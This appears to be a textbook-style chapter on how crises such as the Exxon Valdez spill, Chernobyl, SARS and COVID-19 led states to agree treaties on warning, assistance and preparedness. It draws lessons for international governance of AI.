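# Crises and international cooperation on technology risks: preparedness and resilience in international forums

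## Preparedness, resilience and the idea that crises produce cooperation

Governments cooperate on technology risks through treaties, standards, warning systems and joint plans. They use these to try to limit harm from technologies such as nuclear power, oil tankers, computer networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). Failures often cross borders. A reactor fire in one country can drop fallout on its neighbours, and malicious software can spread to hospitals on another continent within hours.

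States created many of the rules and institutions for dealing with such failures in the years just after one. They agreed on nuclear safety conventions after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and tightened the rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) note that experts had long understood the risks in both cases. This raises the question of why that knowledge was not enough to make states act sooner.

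Wilkinson and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. They argue that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only once the consequences of inaction become too severe, so governments should draft agreements and build institutions before a crisis comes. They state that they do not wish for a crisis. They take their vocabulary from disaster management and their account of how crises lead to cooperation from political science.

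### Crisis, prevention, preparedness and resilience

A crisis is a severe, fast-moving event that forces decisions under time pressure and uncertainty. Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers (2017), in *The Crisis Approach*, trace the classic definition to work from 1989 and break it into the elements of threat, urgency and uncertainty. Lipscy (2020), in *COVID-19 and the Politics of Crisis*, applies the same elements to international relations.

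Boin and colleagues distinguish a crisis, in which harm is imminent but may still be partly averted, from a disaster, in which the harm has already happened. They also think a crisis depends heavily on perception. Politicians, companies and news media try to create a sense of crisis when they want action that would otherwise be impossible, while others work just as hard to play it down. On this account, climate change and future pension deficits are threats, but they seldom feel like crises because they pose no immediate problem.

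The United Nations defines the other terms in a glossary for disaster policy. Prevention means measures that make a harmful event less likely. Under the stricter UN definition, these measures aim to avoid the harm completely, as when a government forbids building in a flood zone or vaccinates against a disease. Preparedness means the plans, contacts, exercises and stocks that people arrange before an event to speed the response. *Preparedness* (2017), from the UN's disaster office, UNDRR, lists contingency plans, stockpiles, evacuation arrangements and field exercises, and adds that these need legal and budgetary backing.

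Resilience is the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running and recover. The United Nations' *Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015–2030* defined it as the ability to resist, absorb, accommodate and recover. The later glossary added "adapt to" and "transform", which broadened the definition considerably. Resilience overlaps with preparedness, which is something people do rather than a property of a system. A hospital that rehearses switching to paper records is preparing, and the rehearsal helps make it resilient by enabling it to keep treating patients while its computers are down.

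An invented example separates the effects. Suppose a country faces a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it 100 units. Its expected yearly loss is the chance times the damage, 0.02 × 100 = 2 units. The country can work on the chance, on the damage, or on both:

| Measure | Yearly chance | Damage if it happens | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 100 | 2 |
| Prevention halves the chance | 1% | 100 | 1 |
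| Preparedness and resilience cut the damage by 40% | 2% | 60 | 1.2 |
| Both | 1% | 60 | 0.6 |

Of the 40 units of damage avoided, perhaps 25 come from a quick, rehearsed response (preparedness) and 15 from back-up systems that keep power and hospitals running (resilience).

Prevention comes out slightly ahead with these numbers, but different numbers could change the result. Preparedness alone does not make an accident any less likely. With prevention alone, an accident still causes the full loss of 100, and a 1% yearly chance amounts to roughly a 40% chance of at least one accident over fifty years (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The UN glossary calls the danger that remains after effective measures "residual risk", and it is the standard reason for keeping emergency services even where prevention works well.

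The savings from prevention and from reducing damage also overlap. Reducing damage saves 0.8 units a year by itself, but only 0.4 once prevention has halved the chance of a crisis, so the two approaches can end up competing for the same budget. For a new technology, nobody knows the actual chance of a crisis, which this example assumes is 2%.

### Why states seldom agree in calm times

The same invented numbers illustrate free-riding. Suppose the damage falls evenly on ten countries and the measure that halves the chance costs 0.5 units a year. Together the ten gain 1 unit a year, but a single country that paid the full cost would get back only 0.1. If all ten split the cost, each pays 0.05 and gains 0.1, but a country that stays out while the other nine pay still gains 0.1 without paying. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and all ten can end up unprotected.

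Timing makes this worse, because prevention costs money now, while its benefit is an accident that doesn't happen, perhaps decades later. If an accident has a 2% chance of happening each year, a government with a four-year term has about a 92% chance of leaving office before one occurs. Boin and colleagues observe that experts may give warnings, but most politicians worry little about problems that lie beyond their own political careers. Still, democracies do occasionally pass forward-looking laws despite the near-term costs to voters, which is the starting point for Fehsenfeld's (2021) study of four efforts to get such laws through the US Congress.

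A state that accepts a limit on a technology wants to know that others are keeping to it, but for some technologies, checking means letting outsiders look at things their owners guard closely. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China cannot accept verification that would give third parties access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) and training processes. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and security reasons to keep vulnerabilities secret. Governments often lack the means to find out for themselves. When Britain announced its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it committed £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues estimate is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

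Rivalry also makes limits harder to agree on, because a limit that applies equally to two states can still look like a loss to the one that believes it is ahead. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of national power, and in March 2026 Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that this competition had brought discussions on global AI rules to a standstill. Middle powers, worried about their access to the technology, had also become less interested in strict rules.

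These obstacles matter more for some risks than for others. Cleaning up oil spills involves few military secrets and little great-power rivalry, so the main obstacles there are free-riding and timing. All four obstacles hinder cooperation on AI.

### Focusing events and policy windows

The standard account of how such blocks give way comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who published a study of US federal policymaking in 1984. He described three "streams" that run more or less independently, rejecting the view that officials identify a problem, commission options and pick the best one. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) outlines these streams. The first is problems competing for attention. The second is proposals, which researchers, officials and interest groups revise over years, often with a different problem in mind. The third is politics, meaning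 elections, interest groups and the public mood, which together determine whether those in power have a motive to act.

Kingdon argues that major change requires problems, policy proposals and politics to come together in a policy window, a limited period when unusual decisions are politically possible. In his account, most windows close before anyone uses them.

A focusing event can open a policy window. It is a sudden, visible, harmful event that puts a problem at the top of the political agenda. Kingdon used the term rather loosely, and the political scientist Thomas Birkland gave it a stricter definition in 1997. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, restates his criteria. The event is sudden and relatively rare; it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm; the harm falls on a particular place or group; and policymakers and the public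 learn of it at practically the same time. The last criterion matters because it leaves officials no time to play the problem down before the public hears of it. Birkland speaks of *potential* focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

The grounding of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in March 1989 is one of the clearest examples of how a crisis can produce cooperation.

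1. The shock draws attention. The spill did highly visible damage, and the public was outraged.
2. The cost of inaction rises. A legislator who stalls an oil spill bill in a quiet year loses nothing by it. After a spill, the same legislator has to explain the delay to angry voters.
3. Vetoes weaken. A veto here is any point at which one person or group can block a decision, such as a committee, a ministry or, in a forum that works by consensus, any single member. According to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Birkland's book *After Disaster*, outrage over the Exxon Valdez ended a fourteen-year logjam in Congress over legislation on spill clean-ups.
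4. Decision-makers adopt a proposal that is ready. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that solutions usually have to exist in advance, because attention tends to move on before anybody can work one out from scratch. They add a slightly counter-intuitive point from Kingdon's work: attention may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists.
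5. Attention fades. The economist Anthony Downs described the pattern in 1972 as a burst of "alarmed discovery" followed by waning interest as people notice what the remedies will cost. DeLeo and colleagues reckon that the window lasts about as long as the public and the media stay focused on the disaster and the recovery.

In July 1989, four months after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, a conference of leading industrial nations in Paris called on the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, to take further measures against pollution from ships. IMO's *International Convention on Oil Pollution Preparedness, Response and Co-operation (OPRC)* followed in November 1990. It is fairly safe to infer from the dates that the spill prompted the Paris call.

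Many shocks produce no policy change. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews four decades of work on Kingdon's model and reports Birkland's finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows. They are more likely to do so when the public already cares about the subject, the cause and the harm are clear, and organised groups are ready to push for change. Later researchers also distinguish between a window for getting a proposal onto the agenda and one for getting it passed, and a shock can open the first without opening the second.

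DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, which capture a great deal of attention but seldom lead to new policy, partly because rival camps flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. They also cite research in which a single event rarely opened a window for policy change, and experience from several events had to build up first.

Many commentators called COVID-19 a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues disagree because experts had expected a pandemic, it unfolded over months, and it did not hit a particular place or group. They still find that it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the national media, so events outside the definition can also make legislators pay attention. A crisis probably has to meet stricter conditions to lead to an international agreement, and those listed by Chatham House include harm that falls on all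 the major powers alike.

### The forums, and what binds their members

Once a window opens, governments need somewhere to negotiate, and the main forums differ in what they can require of their members.

Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but General Assembly resolutions on matters like these are recommendations. The Security Council can take decisions that bind all members, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto them. Elsewhere the UN works largely by consensus, and Wilkinson and colleagues warn that on AI this risks producing texts limited to what every state will accept.

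The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. The broader G20 consists of nineteen countries (including China, India and Russia), the European Union and the African Union. Neither group has a founding treaty or can bind its members. Their leaders issue declarations, which gain legal force only through national laws or later treaties. This informality can be useful. *Is global governance fit for crisis?*, a 2026 article on the political science blog The Loop, credits the G20 with rapid coordination in the 2008 financial crisis, while older formal bodies such as the International Monetary Fund supplied emergency finance.

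Specialised agencies such as the IMO and the World Health Organization each cover one field. They were founded by treaty and have technical staff. They generally cannot give orders to governments, but states negotiate binding treaties through them, and some agencies can adopt regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time.

These differences reflect the distinction between treaties and soft law. A treaty is a written agreement that legally binds the states that formally accept it. Under the oil pollution convention, for example, parties must set up measures for dealing with spills, alone or with other countries, and ships must carry an emergency plan. Soft law consists of declarations, norms and guidelines that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. The United Nations' Sendai Framework, for example, calls on governments to build disaster risk reduction into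 their policies and budgets but does not legally require them to do so.

A treaty gives other states grounds for a legal complaint when a party fails to do what it promised. But few treaties create a body that can force compliance, so a weakly enforced treaty may change behaviour less than a declaration that governments take seriously. Soft law is also much faster to agree, which matters a good deal when attention is short-lived. Leaders can endorse a declaration at the end of a two-day summit, whereas the oil pollution convention entered into force in May 1995, nearly six years after the call from Paris.

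## The Chernobyl accident and the duty to warn other states

Early on 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and caught fire. Radioactive fallout reached Sweden the next day. The Soviet government did not tell other countries about the accident until the evening of 28 April, and no general treaty required it to warn them. Five months later, states had negotiated two treaties, one on warning each other of such accidents and one on helping each other deal with them. They did so at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna body affiliated with the United Nations that promotes civil nuclear power and issues safety standards for it.

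### How Sweden found out

Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show that the first official report to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, was badly wrong. It said that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m., the reactor core was cooling and Pripyat, the town beside the plant, did not need evacuating. Soviet leaders evacuated Pripyat on 27 April after learning more, but still made no announcement.

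On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant went off as employees passed through. The managers suspected their own reactors were the source and sent home everyone they could spare, about 600 people according to Christensen's (1986) news agency report, *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*.

The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives an hour-by-hour account. The institute heard from Forsmark at about 10 a.m. A research centre 200 km down the coast soon reported abnormal readings too, and Finland and Denmark confirmed abnormal readings of their own. At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which analysed the latest filter from its air-sampling station in Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed, and wind data showed that the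 air had passed over the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the Swedes had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which was much closer to Sweden.

Sweden had built the air-sampling network to check compliance with bans on nuclear tests. The country also had 25 fixed radiation monitors left over from the weapons tests of around 1960. Some of these monitors had registered a rise in radiation on 27 April, but nobody began collecting their data systematically until after the Forsmark alarm.

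The Swedes immediately informed their scientific attaché in Moscow and the IAEA, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. That evening the Soviet news agency Tass said in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, the victims were receiving aid and a government commission was at work. Tass gave no radiation figures but mentioned 2,300 accidents and faults at American plants. The White House said it had apparently received no diplomatic notice.

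Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet deputy premier who led the investigation, later blamed the delay in warning other states on a failure to grasp how large the accident was and to foresee that contamination would cross the border. The false first reports partly support this explanation. But the authorities evacuated a town more than a day before Tass published anything, so ignorance can explain only part of the silence.

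### The guidelines of 1984 and 1985

The IAEA had been working on nuclear emergencies for years before the Chernobyl accident. According to the US Congress's audit office, GAO (1985), the agency asked governments in 1982 how ready they were, and 44 of the 56 that replied thought they might need outside help in a major radiation accident. Expert groups then wrote two sets of non-binding advice.

The first group met in April 1983, and its work appeared the following January as the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). The second met in May 1984 and produced the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Both followed the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but neither mentions it, so the connection is partly inferred from the timing. Three Mile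 Island led to no treaty. The Option Space, a blog that has compared such cases for lessons about AI, attributes this to the lack of harm outside the United States.

Soviet experts took part in both groups. The Soviet Union had therefore helped write the advice that neighbouring states should be told of a dangerous release "forthwith", but it did not follow that advice when the Chernobyl accident happened fifteen months after publication. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation" when a reporter asked him whether a treaty would have changed anything in April 1986.

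On 5 May the leaders of the G7 countries, meeting in Tokyo, urged states to build on the IAEA's guidelines and soon draw up a convention committing them to report nuclear accidents and exchange information about them. On 21 May the agency's Board of Governors asked for two international agreements, one on early warning and one on emergency assistance. It told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on the texts by 15 August. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted them on 26 September.

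The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The warning treaty needed the consent of only three states, so it came into force on 27 October. About 60 states had signed by the time Blix reported to the United Nations General Assembly that autumn.

The guidelines had given the negotiators much of their wording, but not all of it survived.

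| | Guidelines of 1985 | Early Notification Convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Release that counts | Might cross or has crossed a border, and could matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same |
| Practical alarm | The plant's emergency plan alerts outside authorities, and its planning zone extends across the border | None |
| Contact points | On call 24 hours a day, with frequent tests of the lines | On call at all times, with no rule on tests |
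| Joint plans and exercises | Recommended | States "may consider" further arrangements |
| Legal force | Advice to neighbouring states | Binding on every party |

Argentina's expert complained in August that the draft left out much of the earlier advice on reportable events and joint planning. Iran's expert wanted it to at least mention advance planning and offered to delete the word "emergency", but he said the American expert still objected. The negotiators secured a legal obligation without some of the detail that would have made it easier to apply.

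Chatham House says the negotiations moved quickly because the IAEA offered a ready place to hold them and the threat to human life was impossible to ignore. The Option Space adds that the Soviet Union was already a member of the agency and that both Cold War blocs trusted its experts. It argues that without the IAEA the work would probably have taken years. That seems plausible given how much of the text already existed, though nobody can test it.

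Most governments also had an interest in a duty to report accidents because they wanted to keep using nuclear power. Italy's expert told the drafting meeting that his government would find this difficult without public support. The duty helped restore confidence and placed little burden on governments, as it did not oblige anyone to alter or close a reactor.

### What triggers the duty

A notification duty is an obligation to report an event to others within a set time. It needs a trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts a set response. Article 1 of the convention, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), contains four conditions, and an accident must meet them all:

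1. It involves a listed facility or activity under the state's jurisdiction or control. The list covers reactors, fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, medical and industrial sources, and radioactive power supplies in spacecraft.
2. Radioactive material is escaping or is likely to.
3. The material has crossed an international border or may do so.
4. The release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state.

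The convention sets no numerical threshold for any of this, such as a dose or a quantity released. The state where the accident happens is also the first to judge whether the third and fourth conditions hold, when it may know little and have reasons to play the accident down.

Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that the duty to warn should also apply whenever a state took emergency measures to protect its own population. The Swiss expert argued that waiting for a release that affected other countries was not really early warning. He also pointed out that European governments had just reacted to the same fallout in very different ways, so they were unlikely to agree on what was "significant".

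Under the proposal, the evacuation of Pripyat on 27 April would have triggered the duty to warn other states, and Moscow could hardly have denied the evacuation. Under the adopted text, Shcherbina could still have argued that nobody expected the contamination to cross the border. Some experts opposed the proposal, arguing that it exceeded their mandate from the Board. In 1987, the European Community adopted a similar trigger for its members, requiring notice when a government takes widespread measures to protect the public.

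### Who must hear, and what they must hear

Once the conditions are met, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, every state that the accident affects or may affect. The convention sets no deadline in hours. The first message covers what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. The IAEA must then pass the warning on to its members, the other parties and any other state at risk.

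A fuller report must follow "promptly". Article 5 lists what belongs in it:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
- its cause, known or assumed, and how it is likely to develop
- the quantity and composition of the release, and the height it reached
- the weather and water conditions that will carry it
- radiation measurements, and protective measures outside the site
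- how the release is likely to behave over time.

A neighbouring state needs information about a radioactive release to forecast where fallout will land. In April 1986 Sweden had to gather much of this information by sending jets and a helicopter into the plume. They found the contaminated air mostly between 200 and 1,000 metres up.

The state has to send only the data it has at the time, and it can mark them as confidential. It must answer follow-up questions "as far as is reasonably practicable". France's expert maintained that a state also implicitly kept the right to withhold information if its national security was at stake. The negotiators dropped an article that would have required affected countries to share their own contamination readings, which Argentina's expert called vital for tracking a radioactive cloud.

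The convention sets no penalty for failing to warn other states. If talks don't settle a dispute within a year, it can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins.

### Military accidents

Military accidents were the hardest issue in the negotiations, which the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. The convention applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which covers military reactors, including those on submarines. It does not oblige states to report accidents with nuclear weapons or fallout from weapons tests.

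Seven countries, including India, Japan and France, had proposed covering every kind of nuclear accident. The American expert replied that weapons accidents were not hazardous enough to justify such detailed duties, and until the day before the final session he was instructed to oppose even an indirect reference to these accidents. India's expert answered that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report and no reason to object.

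The compromise was Article 3 of the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the main list. States hardly need a treaty's permission to issue a warning, so the article's value lay in the pledges that came with it. In September 1986, all five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose weapons accidents likely to affect a neighbour. Those promises were political, whereas the rule for civil accidents is binding.

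### Help in an emergency

On 29 April 1986, Soviet officials were asking Sweden and West Germany how to put out a nuclear fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands Flee Soviet Disaster*. The second treaty, usually called the Assistance Convention, lets a state that needs help with a nuclear accident request it from any other party, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began outside its territory.

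A state that receives a request for help may decline, but it must decide promptly whether it can help and on what terms. Parties also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send, within the limits of their capabilities. The requesting state keeps overall control on its territory, while the assisting team's leader directs the team's work.

The rest deals mostly with legal problems that could delay help. The requesting state pays for any assistance that is not free and returns borrowed equipment when it can. Foreign helpers receive immunity from arrest and lawsuits. The 1984 guidelines had already proposed much of this, including the rule that the requesting state should be responsible for damage the helpers cause. Argentina's expert thought it unfair to put that burden on a country already dealing with a disaster.

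### The alert system today, and its record

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre in Vienna, which opened in 2005, runs the system under both conventions. According to the online reference article *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, national authorities report through a secure web portal, and an IAEA operations manual gives them other channels in case the portal fails. The centre checks a report with the country's official contact point, passes it to the other countries and can arrange help from a register of teams that governments have offered. It also holds regular exercises, which make up for part of what the negotiators left out in 1986.

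The system works best when the source of an accident is obvious. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, Japan was in touch with the IAEA from the first day. Even so, South Korea complained in April that it had received no notice before the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of mildly contaminated water into the Pacific.

The clearest failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. No government had reported a release, and none admitted to one when the IAEA asked. Later studies pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to endanger health, so a government could argue that the release had no "radiological safety significance"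 abroad and that it did not have to report it, even if people near the source faced a greater risk.

As at Forsmark, instruments in other countries detected the release without any help from the responsible state. Radioactive material leaves physical traces that other countries can measure, so a state that keeps quiet runs a real risk of being found out. Anyone who wants to copy the convention for AI incidents has to ask how other states would detect an incident that the responsible state didn't report.

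A more recent concern is that false reports could drown out true ones. In June 2025 regulators from 55 countries met at the IAEA to discuss disinformation in nuclear emergencies, including the effects of generative AI, which can produce convincing text and images in bulk. One account of the meeting comes from a participant from the Internet Governance Project, a research group, who had found in a study of false claims about Fukushima that propagandists cite one another until their claims look credible. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, presented a simulator in which AI floods trainees with hostile comments and trick questions while they practise handling an emergency.

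The participant was sceptical of the IAEA's interest in using AI to detect disinformation. He asked who would decide what was false, and what anyone would do about a false claim once it was flagged. He preferred training staff with simulations and building a wider network of trusted organisations to spread accurate information. This is one attendee's view, and the IAEA had not yet published recommendations when he wrote.

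Rumours were a problem in 1986 as well. While Moscow withheld details, an unconfirmed report put the death toll above 2,000. Swedish authorities were open with their data and kept telling people not to take iodine pills, but pharmacies still sold more of them. The 1985 guidelines had recommended procedures for verifying notifications and for releasing public information on both sides of a border at the same time. The convention includes neither, and both look more useful now that warnings are easy to forge.

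### From warning to safety

States took longer to agree on prevention. In September 1986 Blix said the IAEA would consider mandatory minimum safety standards, but states did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until 1994. Its aims include maintaining effective defences against radiation at nuclear plants, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, according to the text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The preamble, in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), reaffirms that the state with jurisdiction over a plant is responsible for its safety.

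The convention applies to civil nuclear power plants on land. It sets general duties, such as having an independent regulator and assessing safety throughout a plant's life. Every three years the parties submit reports and question one another about them. The convention provides for no international inspections or fines, so the main pressure to comply is the embarrassment of presenting a poor report to the other parties.

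The Fukushima accident led to new efforts to tighten these rules. The IAEA's members agreed on an action plan in 2011, but it was not binding. Switzerland then proposed amending the 1994 convention. The amendment would have required new plants to be designed to prevent accidents and to limit contamination outside the site if one happened. Operators of existing plants would have had to work towards the same goal, which was the more expensive requirement because it could mean rebuilding parts of old reactors.

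The parties held a conference on the amendment in Vienna in February 2015 but did not reach consensus. The United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It keeps the Swiss aim for new plants as a principle and calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable" improvements at existing plants.

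## SARS, COVID-19 and international rules for health emergencies

Governments accepted a duty to report dangerous diseases long before they accepted one for reactor accidents, but for decades it covered only a few diseases. The International Health Regulations are the binding rules under which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) warn one another of outbreaks. The 1969 version covered six diseases, and amendments in 1973 and 1981 cut the list to cholera, plague and yellow fever, according to PAHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), a release from WHO's regional office for the Americas. Governments therefore did not have to report a new infection, even a deadly one.

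In 1995 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, called for a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations because travel and trade were growing and new diseases were spreading across borders. By 2003 the members had still not agreed on a text.

### How SARS restarted the revision

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a previously unknown coronavirus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese authorities reported the outbreak to WHO only on 11 February 2003. Later that month a doctor from the affected province infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, and they carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. WHO issued a global alert in March and then advised travellers to avoid the worst-hit places, although the International Health Regulations then in force gave it no clear authority to do so. By the time the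 outbreak ended in July, about 8,100 people had fallen ill and 774 had died.

China had not broken any reporting rule, because SARS was not one of the three diseases that countries had to report. That made the gap in the regulations hard to defend. In May 2003 the Assembly set up a working group of governments to finish the revision. The Assembly adopted the new regulations in May 2005, and they came into force in June 2007.

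Part of the solution already existed, as Kingdon's model would predict. The Swedish Institute for Infectious Diseases had developed criteria for recognising an international emergency, and by 2003 health officials were testing a prototype on fictional outbreaks. An undated early version, the *Proposed Draft Decision Instrument for Assessment of Public Health Emergencies*, has the same four questions as the final instrument.

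Even so, the revision took two years from the SARS outbreak, compared with five months for the Chernobyl conventions. Governments had more to argue about because the new regulations cover any event that could spread disease or contamination internationally, as well as how countries treat foreign travellers and goods.

### The decision instrument in Annex 2

Annex 2 of the regulations is a flowchart with guidance on how to use it. Officials start by checking a short list. According to the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype always requires notification. For other potentially international events, including those of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

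1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

The state must notify WHO if any two answers are positive. If fewer than two are positive, it does not notify yet, but it must reassess when it learns more.

The two-answer rule makes the trigger much easier to meet than the one in the nuclear convention, which also has four conditions but requires all of them. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. Eleven of these require notification under Annex 2, and only one would under an all-four rule. (The combinations are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean eleven times as many notifications.)

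Eleven more specific questions help officials answer the four main ones, and a yes to any of them is enough for a yes to the main question it falls under. One of them, under travel and trade, is whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. Such requests can therefore bring a government closer to a duty to report an outbreak it is trying to keep quiet.

Suppose a hospital in a border town treats four farm workers for pneumonia one winter. A week later it has had 14 patients, three of whom have died, and two nurses are ill. Laboratories have ruled out every known cause, and one patient drove a lorry across the border shortly before falling ill.

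| Question | First Monday | Second Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No: four mild cases | Yes: three deaths and infected staff |
| Unusual or unexpected? | No: pneumonia is common in winter | Yes: the cause is unknown |
| Risk of international spread? | No: no known travel | Yes: a patient crossed the border |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | No | No |
| Result | Reassess later | Notify WHO |

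On the first Monday, the health ministry could still consult WHO informally. By the second, it had three positive answers, and two are enough to require formal notification.

The ministry must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing its assessment. An annex requires countries to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. If the hospital's second report reaches the ministry at 9 a.m. on Monday and officials finish the assessment at noon on Tuesday, the notification is due by noon on Wednesday. If the ministry took the full 48 hours to assess the report and another 24 to notify WHO, the notification would go out on Thursday morning. These limits do not cover delays before the report reaches the ministry, such as a local official holding it back for two weeks.

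The affected state answers the four questions itself, so its government could answer no. The regulations do more to address this than the nuclear convention does. WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* lets WHO act on reports from other sources, including the press, and ask the state to verify them. The state must send an initial reply and whatever information it has within 24 hours. Other countries should report imported cases, also within 24 hours where practicable. If a state turns down WHO's offer to help assess a serious event, WHO should share what it knows with other governments.

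WHO also keeps most notifications confidential until it declares an emergency, confirms international spread or finds that local control is failing. This protects a country that reports early from losing trade and tourism over a false alarm, but it leaves other governments less informed for a while.

### How WHO declares an emergency

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response.

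The director-general first consults the affected state. If they disagree for more than 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. The state may put its case to the committee but may not postpone the meeting. The committee advises, but the director-general makes the final decision, even against the state's wishes. No official has comparable power under the nuclear convention. Some researchers have proposed a similar emergency declaration for AI incidents.

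The declaration has fairly weak legal effects. The director-general issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or isolating patients, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice". They lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them. A state may impose stricter measures than WHO recommends, but if these significantly disrupt international traffic, it must give WHO its public health reasons. The regulations impose no fines, and arbitration is compulsory only for states that have agreed to it.

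The system's binding rules mostly concern information. The weakness is that a country that reports promptly can suffer from other countries' reactions, and WHO can do little more than advise against them.

### What happened with COVID-19

WHO's office in China learned of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, from a notice on the website of the city's health commission. WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day, and the government replied on 3 January 2020, after the 24-hour deadline set by the regulations. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January. Two days later Thailand reported the first case outside China, and on 20 January Chinese officials confirmed that the virus was passing between people.

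The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency on 30 January, 30 days after the first notice. WHO knew of about 7,800 confirmed cases by then, 82 of them outside China.

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a review that WHO set up at its members' request, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency by 22 January 2020, eight days earlier than it did. The panel criticized governments much more harshly for what they did next, calling February 2020 a lost month in which most of them waited to see what would happen. Many governments acted only after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, although that word had no legal meaning under the regulations at the time. A faster declaration would therefore probably have helped only a little.

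When governments did act, they mostly acted alone. Many closed their borders to travellers although WHO had advised against such restrictions. The World Trade Organization counted about 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other goods by late April 2020. Wilkinson and colleagues describe how widely domestic policies also differed: Sweden relied heavily on voluntary measures, China tried to stop all transmission with strict quarantines, and New Zealand had early success in eliminating the virus.

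Cooperation on vaccines fell short. COVAX, a joint scheme for buying and distributing them, aimed to deliver 2 billion doses in 2021 but delivered less than half of that, while rich countries had reserved much of the early supply for themselves. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments stopped flights from southern Africa within days, which gave countries a strong reason to hesitate before reporting new variants.

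The official COVID-19 death toll is more than 7 million. Wilkinson and colleagues also cite estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years.

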